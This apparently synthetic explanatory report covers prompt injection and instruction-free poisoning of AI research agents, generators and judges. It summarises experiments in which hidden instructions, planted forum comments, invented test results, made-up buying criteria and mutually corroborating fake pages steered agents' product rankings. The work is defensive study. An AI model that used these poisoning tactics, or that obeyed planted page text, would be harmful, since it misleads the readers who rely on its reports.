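# Untrusted content as a security boundary in AI content pipelines

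## How outside text enters an AI content pipeline

An AI content pipeline is a chain of programs, built on large language models, that turns a short request into a finished text such as a news digest, a market report or a buyer's guide. A common design divides the work among three components. The *research agent* plans searches, reads outside sources and takes notes. The *generator* turns the notes and sources into finished prose. The *judge*, also a language model, scores the draft, compares it with rival drafts or approves it for release. Each transfer of output from one component to the next is a *hand-off*. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity already offer research agents that can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes and return a report with citations, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Deep Research Agents*.

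Much of what an AI content pipeline reads is *untrusted content*, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the pipeline's operator or user could have written or altered. On the open web, that covers nearly everything. The most obvious example is *user-generated content*, such as forums, wikis and other pages that the public can edit or comment on. A *trust boundary* is security engineers' term for a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component and therefore needs a check. A research agent is useful because it reads pages its user never would, but this also means that anyone who can get text into what it reads may influence the result.

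### One forum page, followed through the pipeline

Suppose a consumer website runs such a pipeline, and an editor asks it for a buyer's guide to household water filters, ranked by how well they remove lead. The search results include a long forum thread about old pipes, where someone with a stake in a hypothetical brand, Tarnwell, has left two comments. One contains a planted instruction, in type too faint for a human reader to notice, that asks AI systems to rank Tarnwell first. The other contains a planted claim, written in the tone of an ordinary customer, which cites a made-up independent laboratory test in which Tarnwell removed 99% of lead.

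The research agent receives its operator's instructions, the editor's request, its own plan and search history, and the text of the thread, including both comments. The faint type offers no protection, because a model that works from the page's text receives the words without their visual formatting. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that instructions invisible to the user could still steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser when it read the page.

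Next, the generator receives the notes, a list of links and perhaps some excerpts. If the research agent followed the planted instruction, the notes rank Tarnwell first but omit the instruction, so the ranking looks like the agent's own finding. If the agent copied the comment into an excerpt, the generator receives the full instruction and may follow it. The notes also reduce the forum claim to one line, that Tarnwell removed 99% of lead in an independent test, and either link to the forum or leave it out. Generators seldom have reason to doubt such a line. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for organisations that deploy several agents together, states that language models implicitly trust upstream output because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

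The material an operator gives the judge limits which problems it can notice. If the judge receives only the draft and a list of criteria, it sees a fluent guide that ranks Tarnwell first and has no source to check it against. A judge that also opens the cited pages will read the forum thread, including the planted instruction, and may be the only component after the research agent to do so. The claim passes either way, because the guide attributes a 99% figure to the thread and the thread does contain that figure.

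Luo and colleagues mark five trust boundaries in a research agent, which they number B1 to B5. The table places them on the example.

| Boundary | What meets there | In the water-filter pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The user and the agent; the request may itself be malicious | The editor's request, harmless in this case |
| B2 | The agent and the search engines and web pages it uses | The forum thread, with both planted comments |
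| B3 | Result slots and outside observers: advertisers or a compromised search service can insert results, and a search provider can see every query | A paid slot that could lift Tarnwell's own page above the thread |
| B4 | Evidence already read and the next round of planning; also delegation and shared memory among sub-agents | A follow-up search for the supposed laboratory test; the notes on their way to the generator |
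| B5 | The report and whoever uses it, human or machine | The draft before the judge; the published guide before its readers |

Luo and colleagues call B2 the widest and most studied of the five. Their scheme describes one research agent that retrieves, plans, integrates evidence and writes. It has no separate judge, so this report extends it to place the generator and the judge. B4 is easy to overlook because no outside page crosses it directly. But an agent that has just read about a laboratory test may well search for that test, and whoever invented the test can have a page ready for that search to find. After B5, the path can also loop back, because a published guide becomes a web page that other research agents read.

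### Why the boundary is hard to keep

A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. In the example, the sequence contains the website's operating instructions, the editor's request and then the forum thread. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Developers can make an attack harder by wrapping the thread in tags or training the model to give the operator's words priority. But David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that such measures add a distinction between instruction and data to a technology that has none.

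In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the Amazon researchers Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) point out that useful content sometimes contains instructions an agent must follow to do its job. A flat rule against following instructions in outside pages would therefore not work either. For example, a certification body might direct readers of its page to look up each filter in a separate register, and a competent research agent would do so.

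Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, by analogy with database injection attacks. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could override the request to translate it. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a 13 May 2022 post by the user @himbodhisattva. In those early cases, the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker, without using the system directly, places instructions in outside content so that a model reading it will follow them.

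SQL, the database language behind the comparison, expresses commands as text. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, and the database runs any SQL the visitor typed. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with a placeholder and the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped prompts could be built the same way, but by April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models. One OpenAI model already accepted instruction and input as separate fields but had remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

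So the comparison does not extend to the remedy. Ordinary injection exploits a parser that fails to separate code from data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a 2026 analysis of add-on instruction packages for agents, attributes prompt injection to the lack of any defined separation, which leaves no faulty parser to repair. Even a perfect repair would not keep out false information. A parameterised query stores false and true values alike, and a model that treated the whole forum thread strictly as data would still have read the claim that Tarnwell removes 99% of lead.

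David C recommends a different comparison, with the *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which to use for each file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. Users could then give the compiler only the access they already had.

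The pipeline resembles a classical confused deputy in that it can edit the website's buyer's guide, while a stranger on a forum cannot. Engineers can fix the classical problem. Hardy's compiler, for example, could use a separate capability for each file it wrote. But a model that ranks five filters draws on the operator's instructions, the editor's request and the forum thread at once, and nobody can give it a separate authority for each word. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit both the likelihood of confusion and the damage it can do.

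The planted page is not a confused-deputy attack under the strict definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), which requires an authenticated user who lacks permission for a resource that the agent is allowed to access. In the example, the editor has every permission needed, and the author of the comments is not a user of the pipeline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which untrusted content from a tool borrows the authority of the human who set the task. That wording fits the planted instruction but fits the planted claim poorly, because an agent that notes down the 99% figure is using its authority to read and summarise as its operator intended.

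### Commands and claims

The second comment in the thread is an example of *instruction-free manipulation*, a separate class of attack in which outside content changes a model's conclusions through false, slanted or selective claims, without any instruction. This gives many defences nothing to act on. Luo and colleagues observe that methods for separating instructions from data assume that an attack contains instructions. In experiments, however, planted pages without any have changed research agents' conclusions.

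Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on 90 tasks in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. Within each task, they kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied only how the planted text argued for it. With a defence that detects and removes suspected injections, attacks that directly stated the attacker's objective succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for attacks that misreported the current state and 9.5% for attacks that reinterpreted a displayed value. The detector explains only part of the first difference, because false reports also worked better than stated objectives when there was no defence. Reinterpretations did not have that advantage without the defence, so their higher success rate can be attributed more directly to the detector.

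Zhang and colleagues draw the line between injection and misinformation in a different place. They count content as injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it is phrased as a command. Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a refund from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, and the buyer's evidence asserts $1,074.99. The buyer's claim is injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false story of damage would be misinformation. By this test, the Tarnwell claim is injection if the editor named certified test results as the basis for the ranking, and misinformation if the editor wanted to know what people on forums report. The authority test matches what a user cares about, but it requires someone to specify who may decide what. Every user request in the benchmark does this, but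 an ordinary request for a buyer's guide does not.

### Three questions a label might answer

One response is to track where text came from. *Provenance* is a record of a piece of content's origin and what it passed through. A *trust label* is a mark on the content that sets how far it may influence the system. To set the label sensibly, people have to know whether it is meant to show who published the content, whether anyone has altered it, or whether it is true.

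A label can reliably record that the thread came from the forum's web address, which identifies the publisher but not the author of the comment. Luo and colleagues consider this the basic weakness of filtering by source. Such filtering uses the publisher's identity as a proxy for credibility, so when an attacker edits someone else's page, the attacker's text is judged by that publisher's identity.

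If the research agent computes a checksum (a short code derived from the text) when it fetches the thread, the judge can later confirm that the text has not been altered. This check detects only alteration, so the Tarnwell comment would pass, because it was already false when its author posted it. An intact copy may also differ from what a human visitor sees, because a server can recognise a research agent and send it a special version of the page. This trick, called cloaking, is long familiar from search engines, but none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded examines it specifically for research agents.

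Establishing whether a page is true requires evidence from outside it. A citation check confirms only that the guide agrees with its source. A program outside the model that enforces the labels can keep the forum thread from choosing the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, but Zhang and colleagues note that such systems also do not by themselves establish that the content they admit is true.

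### What the success figures measure

Experiments on these attacks usually report two quantities. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, with or without an attack. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark for agents with tools, reports utility both ways, and under attack it counts a task as solved only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. Both quantities are needed because a pipeline that refused to read the web would have an attack success rate of zero but could not research a buyer's guide.

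A low attack success rate can hide a model's failure to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo. The attack success rate was zero under the model's default prompt, but the logs showed that the model had often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The experimenters therefore switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

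Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare for several reasons, the first being that studies can define the attacker's goal differently. Suppose that in 100 runs of the water-filter pipeline, 60 guides cite the forum thread, 40 recommend Tarnwell somewhere, 15 rank it first, and 12 of those 15 get past the judge. A study could report any of these four numbers as the attack success rate.

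How attempts are counted matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising, while the second submitted a single response. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

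Scoring also adds error, often because a language model does it. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, only because the scorer makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

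The 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded used more than ten incompatible measures of success, on collections that ranged from a few pages to more than seventy thousand. The studies also differ in what the attacker knows, and an attacker who can guess only the topic of a guide faces a harder task than one who knows the exact query. Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these difficulties because the pages, the goal and the counting rule stay fixed, though a scorer that makes different errors on different systems can still distort them.

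## Experiments on research agents

### How an agent chooses what to read

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal research agent that can query a search engine, fetch a page, or stop and write. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a *snippet*, the short extract shown under the link. The agent uses these to decide which pages to open. Everything it reads is added to the task history, which is part of the model's input when it writes the next query.

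Research agents need this loop because nobody knows in advance which questions the first pages will raise. The loop is also the weak point at the boundary Luo and colleagues call B4, where a planted mention of a laboratory test can make the agent search for that test.

Yu and colleagues catalogued ways that agents fail even when nobody is attacking them. Some rely on snippets and never open the source. Others rely too heavily on whatever they found first and leave contradictions between sources unresolved. On long tasks, agents can drift from the request to side issues in the pages they have read. An attacker could exploit any of these failures.

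The name of the website also affects what models select. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and found that every model favoured some sites and avoided others. They then examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where a model selected just one of the two. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Models also selected identical text more often when the experimenters relabelled it with a favoured site, so the name itself has an effect. The models were choosing things for a user to buy, book or read, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Still, an attacker may gain more by planting text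 in someone else's page on a site that models already favour than by creating a new page on an unknown site.

### What different attackers can do

Luo and colleagues sort attackers by level of capability and count how many of their 34 studies consider each level. A study can count toward more than one level.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: the failure needs no attacker, as when an agent makes up a reference | 1 |
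| C1 | Publish their own pages | 23 |
| C2 | Edit or comment on existing pages that belong to others | 3 |
| C3 | Put entries into search results, for example through advertising slots or a compromised search service | 2 |
| C4 | Send the agent malicious requests as a user | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service, a page-fetching service or a sub-agent | 0 |

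The numbers are not a strict ranking. A C5 attacker can see what the agent searches for but cannot change what it finds, while whoever wrote the Tarnwell comments in the water-filter example needs only C2. Most of the research is on people who publish new pages, which must then compete for a place in the search results. A C2 attacker can avoid that competition by choosing a page that already ranks well.

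### Thirteen words on a popular page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested a C2 attacker. They sampled 176 questions from a set of 4,334 on 199 topics. The sample has 11 clusters, each covering one topic in many phrasings, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a dating app after a divorce. They chose topics that people often consult forums about and where manipulation could be profitable, so the sample does not represent web searches in general. They put the questions to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

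User-generated pages made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of them came from Reddit. For an attacker, though, the overall share matters less than how often the same page comes back. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov define the *recurrence* of a page u, for an agent A and a cluster of questions Q, as

ρ_A(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which A retrieves u) ÷ (number of questions in Q).

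OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners, giving the video a recurrence of 1. Each system retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 clusters. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 such pages in common, so a single edit to one of these pages could reach both systems.

The experimenters built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and the search service, to test the effect of editing a web page without changing the live page. When a search returns the chosen page, GEOSTORM appends the planted text to the genuine content and passes both on. Otherwise it does nothing, so the attacker cannot force a page into the results. In the main experiment, the planted text was about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or restaurant. GEOSTORM added it to the page's snippet because Reddit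 blocks the simple page downloads that these systems use, so they normally receive only a snippet of a thread.

For each run the experimenters recorded whether the altered text reached the agent (E, for exposure), whether the report cited the altered page, and whether the report mentioned the invented name (M). No report mentioned an invented name without exposure, so

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E].

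Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a researcher gives an agent 200 questions about water filters, one per run. The altered forum thread reaches the agent in 120 runs, so Pr[E] is 0.6. Of those 120 reports, 54 mention Tarnwell, so Pr[M | E] is 0.45. Over all 200 runs, the chance of a mention is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Studies of the same runs could therefore report either 45% or 27%, depending on whether they count only the runs in which the thread reached the agent or all of them.

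This is what happened with one altered page per cluster:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the invented name, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report cited the altered page, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

The study's abstract and introduction define its best-known figure, 38–51%, differently. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. The introduction describes it as the share that mention the invented name the attacker was promoting, counting only runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent. The results support the introduction. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the name and 34–61% cited the altered page. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's mistaken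 description.

Neither measure quite captures harm, because a report can cite a forum thread for its honest comments, and a mention may be a passing reference or a top recommendation.

Whether the planted text got through depended heavily on whether the search returned the altered page. When the experimenters altered three pages per cluster instead of one, exposure rose to 66–88% and mentions over all runs to 33–46%. Co-STORM takes every retrieved snippet into its knowledge base, while OmniThink, the least affected system, keeps only the three passages most similar to the section it is writing. Results varied even more by topic. Given exposure, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The experimenters guess that an unknown towing firm fits naturally into a thread about such firms, while models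 handle an unknown coin more cautiously. The attack never got started on weight-loss supplements because few user-generated pages recurred for that topic.

A second experiment gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end, on up to three pages per cluster. The planted words made up 0.5–3.9% of the text retrieved, yet 30–53% of exposed runs, or 18–31% of all runs, produced a mention. The abstract also mislabels this result as a citation rate from poisoning an entire subreddit. After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind, the experimenters tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about medical supplements. Co-STORM mentioned a non-existent compound in 46 of the 460 reports.

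Two choices in the main experiment favour the attacker. The experimenters picked the target pages from the systems' own search records for the same questions, which an outsider would not usually have. GEOSTORM also guarantees that the planted words appear in the snippet, whereas a real search engine shows only part of a long thread and might never show a new comment. The whole-thread experiment avoids the second problem, so its lower figures are the safer estimate. Placing the text at the end, however, disadvantages the attacker, since a popular comment near the top of a thread would be more likely to survive when a system cuts the page short.

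### One unreliable result among real ones

In the forum experiments, the altered page could appear repeatedly within a single run. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how agents handle a bad source that appears only once, among ordinary results. Their attacker is at level C3. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. Each case pairs a harmless question with one unreliable page, which a language model generated and the researchers added to the end of the genuine results. Agents that searched more than once saw this page only in the first search. An attack succeeded if the final answer showed the specific harm the case was designed to produce.

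The experiments tested each of 17 models in up to three agent designs. The simplest searches once for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. In the second, the model decides whether to search and can do so up to three times. The third, deep research, splits up the question, searches, reviews what it has found and searches again. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 90.5% in the first design, 77.8% in the second and 57.4% in the third. The lowest rate in the study was 4.6%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second design.

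A further test suggests that deep research designs were safer mostly because they searched more, rather than because they reflect. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to make exactly nine searches in either design, the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time in the second design and 46.2% in the deep research design. A model free to choose how many searches to make often stopped early in the second design. Each extra search diluted the planted pages by bringing in more genuine ones and no more planted ones. The same dilution would not occur if an attacker could place an entry in the results of every search.

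False information was far more effective than hidden commands. In the deep research design, GPT-4.1-mini was misled in 77.2% of the misinformation cases but only 9.4% of those with injected instructions. In the second design, GPT-5 resisted every injected instruction but remained vulnerable to other risks. These results fit the earlier point that defences against planted commands don't stop false claims, which contain no command to block. Users would also have trouble noticing the problem, since an automated rater in the second design found the answers about as helpful with the bad page (92.2 out of 100) as without it (91.4).

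These rates are weak evidence of how often agents mislead people in practice, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Their 300 test cases include only attacks that had already succeeded against a small model, Qwen3-8B. Two smaller observations are closer to ordinary use. Of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical user queries, 4.3% came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. Across 1,000 health questions, turning search on changed a model's yes-or-no answer 46 times, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

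### Steering the later searches

More searching dilutes the effect of a planted page only if the attacker can't influence what the agent searches for. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can influence the searches. They used GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search, uses the results to list subtasks, and then searches for each one separately. The attacker publishes up to five documents that argue for a false account of a topic. In one example, the question was about the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed.

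Across 25 questions, five planted documents produced an average contamination score of 26.4%. This figure is a different kind of quantity from an attack success rate. For each report, a model extracts 30 claims, decides which of them match the planted documents, and gives every claim a weight from 4, for a checkable fact, to 8, for a claim that frames how the reader sees the whole topic. The score is

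(total weight of the matching claims) ÷ (total weight of all 30 claims).

On average, about a quarter of a report's weighted content came from the attacker's account. The experimenters chose the weights, but other weightings gave the same pattern.

Pan and colleagues' most informative experiment separates two ways planted documents could do harm. They might crowd out honest evidence within each subtask, or they might change the list of subtasks. The researchers took the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then held each list fixed and varied how many planted documents were available to the later searches.

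| Subtask list taken from a run with | One document available later | Five documents available later |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the milder list, four extra documents made no difference, presumably because the agent rarely ran searches that would have returned them. With the more heavily influenced list, a single document raised the score to 22.8%. Most of the damage had happened by the time the agent finished its plan. A defence that keeps later queries tied to the original question reduced the score in these tests.

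The false account persisted when the agent did more rounds of research. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16%, but the planted material changed form. In shallow runs, it appeared openly as a way of framing the topic. In deeper runs, it appeared as premises that looked factual, which gave a reader less reason to suspect a slant.

The conditions favored the attack, however. With five planted documents, 52.3% of the documents the agent retrieved contained planted content, far more than the single page in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. Results also varied by system. On a subset of 10 questions, GPT Researcher scored 38.5%, against 15.9% for a second open framework, DeerFlow, and 7.5% for a third, Perplexica, which retrieves fewer documents and filters them more strictly.

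### Changing the question instead of the answer

Luo and colleagues compared three strategies under the same conditions. They built an offline sandbox covering 20 real product types, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, with five invented products in each. Every product had fixed scores on four ordinary buying criteria. In each type, one product led on three of the four criteria and was therefore the right answer, while the attacker wanted the third-best product to rank first. A language model wrote 18 honest pages for each type, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. A sparse version of the sandbox kept only six of these pages per type, to imitate a topic that few people write about. The agent searched in three rounds and ended its report with a ranking. They ran the agent with three models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, for 100 runs per condition.

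The attacker, at level C1, always had three new pages on three different sites and never knew the agent's queries. In the promotion condition, the pages praised the target as the best product overall. In the instruction condition, the same pages also included a sentence asking AI systems to rank the target first. In the third condition, which Luo and colleagues call *agenda seeding*, the pages introduced a made-up criterion, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for power stations, and reported that the target did very well on it. These pages contained no instruction and never called the target the best.

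| Planted pages | Target ranked first (18 honest pages / 6) | Right answer ranked first (18 honest pages / 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Promotion | 0% / 6% | 98% / 93% |
| Promotion with instruction | 5% / 1% | 94% / 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% / 28% | 80% / 64% |

Agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in 99–100% of runs, but still sided with the honest pages. If Luo and colleagues had measured success by citations, promotion would have looked almost perfectly effective. It failed because both sets of pages addressed the same question, which product is best, and the honest pages were more numerous and consistent with one another. The added instruction called for the same outcome as the promotion, so the same evidence weighed against it. Training against planted commands may also have helped the agents resist it, but the experiment cannot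 separate the two effects.

This comparison does not detect an invented criterion. The attacker made up the Transient Load Stability Index, so no honest page mentions it, and all the evidence about it supports the target's lead. Honest pages are still the majority on the four ordinary criteria, but the ranking now also depends on how much the new criterion should count, and only the attacker's pages discuss that. One of them was a buying guide that gave the agent little reason to be suspicious, because it otherwise agreed with mainstream opinion and did not mention the target.

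With six honest pages, Qwen ranked the target first in 47.5% of runs, Kimi in 30% and DeepSeek in 7.5%. Every DeepSeek report discussed the invented criterion, but the criterion seldom determined the ranking. All three models discounted promotion well, so judging whether a criterion deserves any weight seems to be a separate skill.

The agent went on to search for the invented criterion by name in 72% of runs with the full set of honest pages and 88% of runs with the sparse set. This looks like the steering Pan and colleagues found, but the attack depended on it less here. With the sparse set, 82% of runs had already found the attacker's pages about the criterion in the first round, through general queries about the product. Limiting the agent to one round of search roughly halved the attack's success rate with two of the models, from 12.5% to 6.2%, though with so few runs the difference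 could be chance. The two studies are compatible if steering matters most when an ordinary query would not find the planted page.

### What sandboxes cannot show

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial deep research product. Such a test places false content where the product will read it and traces the effect through to the report. GEOSTORM intercepts searches in open systems, but outsiders cannot do this with a commercial product because its searches run on the company's own servers. They would instead have to publish the false content publicly, where it could mislead anyone who came across it.

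For commercial products, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could therefore examine only which pages the finished reports cited. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the 5,157 citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 in those from OpenAI Deep Research. The OpenAI figure may be low because the product rarely retrieves such pages, discards them, or reads them without citing them. In the last case, a planted comment could still influence the report without its page appearing in the references.

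A sandbox also leaves out much of what would happen to a planted page on the open web. A comment has to get past the forum's moderators, enter the search engine's index and still rank well when someone asks the question. Nobody measured these steps in the experiments above. Luo and colleagues ranked pages with BM25, a standard formula based on matching words, over a few hundred pages written by one model. Pan and colleagues simulated a ranking that ignores a site's reputation, the age of a page and spam filters, so they describe their web results as an upper bound. The choice of model adds further uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, wrote all the reports in the forum experiments. The gap between 90.5% and 4.6% in the study by Dong and colleagues suggests that one system's rate does not reliably predict another's.

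Other simplifications may understate how effective real attacks would be. Dong and colleagues used the same planted page against every agent and did not ask the model that wrote it to be persuasive. A real attacker could spend months revising the page in response to what a product recommends.

The companies that run these products could answer some of these questions without misleading anyone. Dong and colleagues excluded commercial systems because their method requires control of the search tool, but a company's own testers have that control. Luo and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work with vendors on end-to-end tests in closed copies of the product.

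## Experiments on generators

After a research agent opens a poisoned page, the other material it has read may still outweigh the planted claim. Nothing requires the generator to judge the credibility of each source separately. According to Luo and colleagues, most systems leave that judgement to the model, which relies on how authoritative a source looks, whether it agrees with other sources and how recent it is. An attacker can imitate all of these.

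The model may also be unable to tell who wrote what. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, point out that a browsing tool may merge an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one block of text. In the water-filter example, the model could then treat the comment about Tarnwell as part of the forum's own advice.

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes two ways to add citations. Usually the model writes a source number after a claim, as it would write any other word, and the program turns the number into a link. In the other design, a later pass adds citations to the finished draft. Neither design requires the citation to name the page that produced the claim. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that, with no attacker involved, citations fully supported only about half the sentences from AI search engines (cited in Luo and colleagues).

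### Passing on one false document

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested a simple case of manipulation without instructions. Each of 19 models received one deceptive document, presented as a search result, and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 60 documents covered charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products.

The models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. The results depended heavily on topic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rejected all ten healthcare documents and accepted all ten charity appeals. Larger models were not reliably more sceptical, and in several families a smaller model did better.

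Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 relayed 90% of the documents with neither, 45% with the refutation, 25% with the background check and 6.7% with both. For all 19 models, the background check worked better than the refutation. Every document was deceptive, so the experiment cannot show how often such warnings would make a model discard material that was not deceptive.

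The warnings were also correct and ready-made. A real pipeline would have to produce its own, and Schlichtkrull proposes using automated fact-checking to do this. The best fact-checking systems at the time reached the right verdict on 60–65% of real-world claims, and an attacker can also plant false evidence where a fact-checker will look.

### When false evidence looks corroborated

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would find such warnings themselves. Using their benchmark, HAE-GEO, the researchers gave 10 agents 120 shopping questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned pages that promoted invented brands.

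The experimenters wrote three versions of the poisoned pages, all making the same false claims. In the bare version, personal or community posts asserted the claim. The camouflaged version worked it into guides, rankings and reviews. The corroborated version surrounded it with ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback, so that the pieces of false evidence seemed to support one another. Each version used the same number of pages, so a difference between versions reflects how the claim was presented.

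Bi and colleagues measured a *fooled rate*:

(runs in which the agent saw an invented brand and endorsed it) ÷ (runs in which the agent saw an invented brand).

Even the phrase "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. Each agent ran once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that warned about poisoned evidence. The table gives the results for four of the ten agents.

| Agent's model | Bare claim (standard / warning) | Camouflaged (standard / warning) | Corroborated (standard / warning) |
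|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% / 54.7% | 63.8% / 51.7% | 65.1% / 46.8% |

On average, corroboration made the agents worse at recognising bad evidence, though it did not make every model easier to fool. Another model scored recognition from 0 to 2, and under the standard prompt the average fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for corroborated ones. Bi and colleagues call this the *corroboration trap*.

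The warning prompt raised the share of runs in which the agent checked the invented brand from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new, unpoisoned page. The share was 17% for all three versions, yet endorsements under the warning prompt still rose from 28.6% for bare claims to 38.6% for corroborated ones. A check may find no refutation, because honest pages do not review a brand that doesn't exist, so the agent has to treat the lack of one as a warning.

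In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, agents given the warning prompt made few corrections, mainly because they seldom checked an invented brand they had already accepted. They visibly accepted a brand and then checked it in only 23 runs, and dropped it in 17 of those. These figures don't support the paper's broader conclusion that checking rarely leads to correction. Even the narrower explanation is uncertain, because acceptance is visible in the logs only when a model writes it down, and GPT-5.6 Sol's logs contain no intermediate text. The warning also led agents to make 1.8 more tool calls per question on average, and made all ten agents' answers less useful.

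A model may recognise a misleading document when checking is its only task but still rely on it during a long investigation. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, kept only documents that several models had classified as misleading, and research agents still adopted their false conclusions. Defences applied before and after the agents' research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The tests included Google's Gemini Deep Research, although Luo and colleagues class the study as a simulation. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a related failure, in which agents did not consistently look up and reconcile the underlying records when one plausible page offered a direct answer.

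### True evidence for the wrong question

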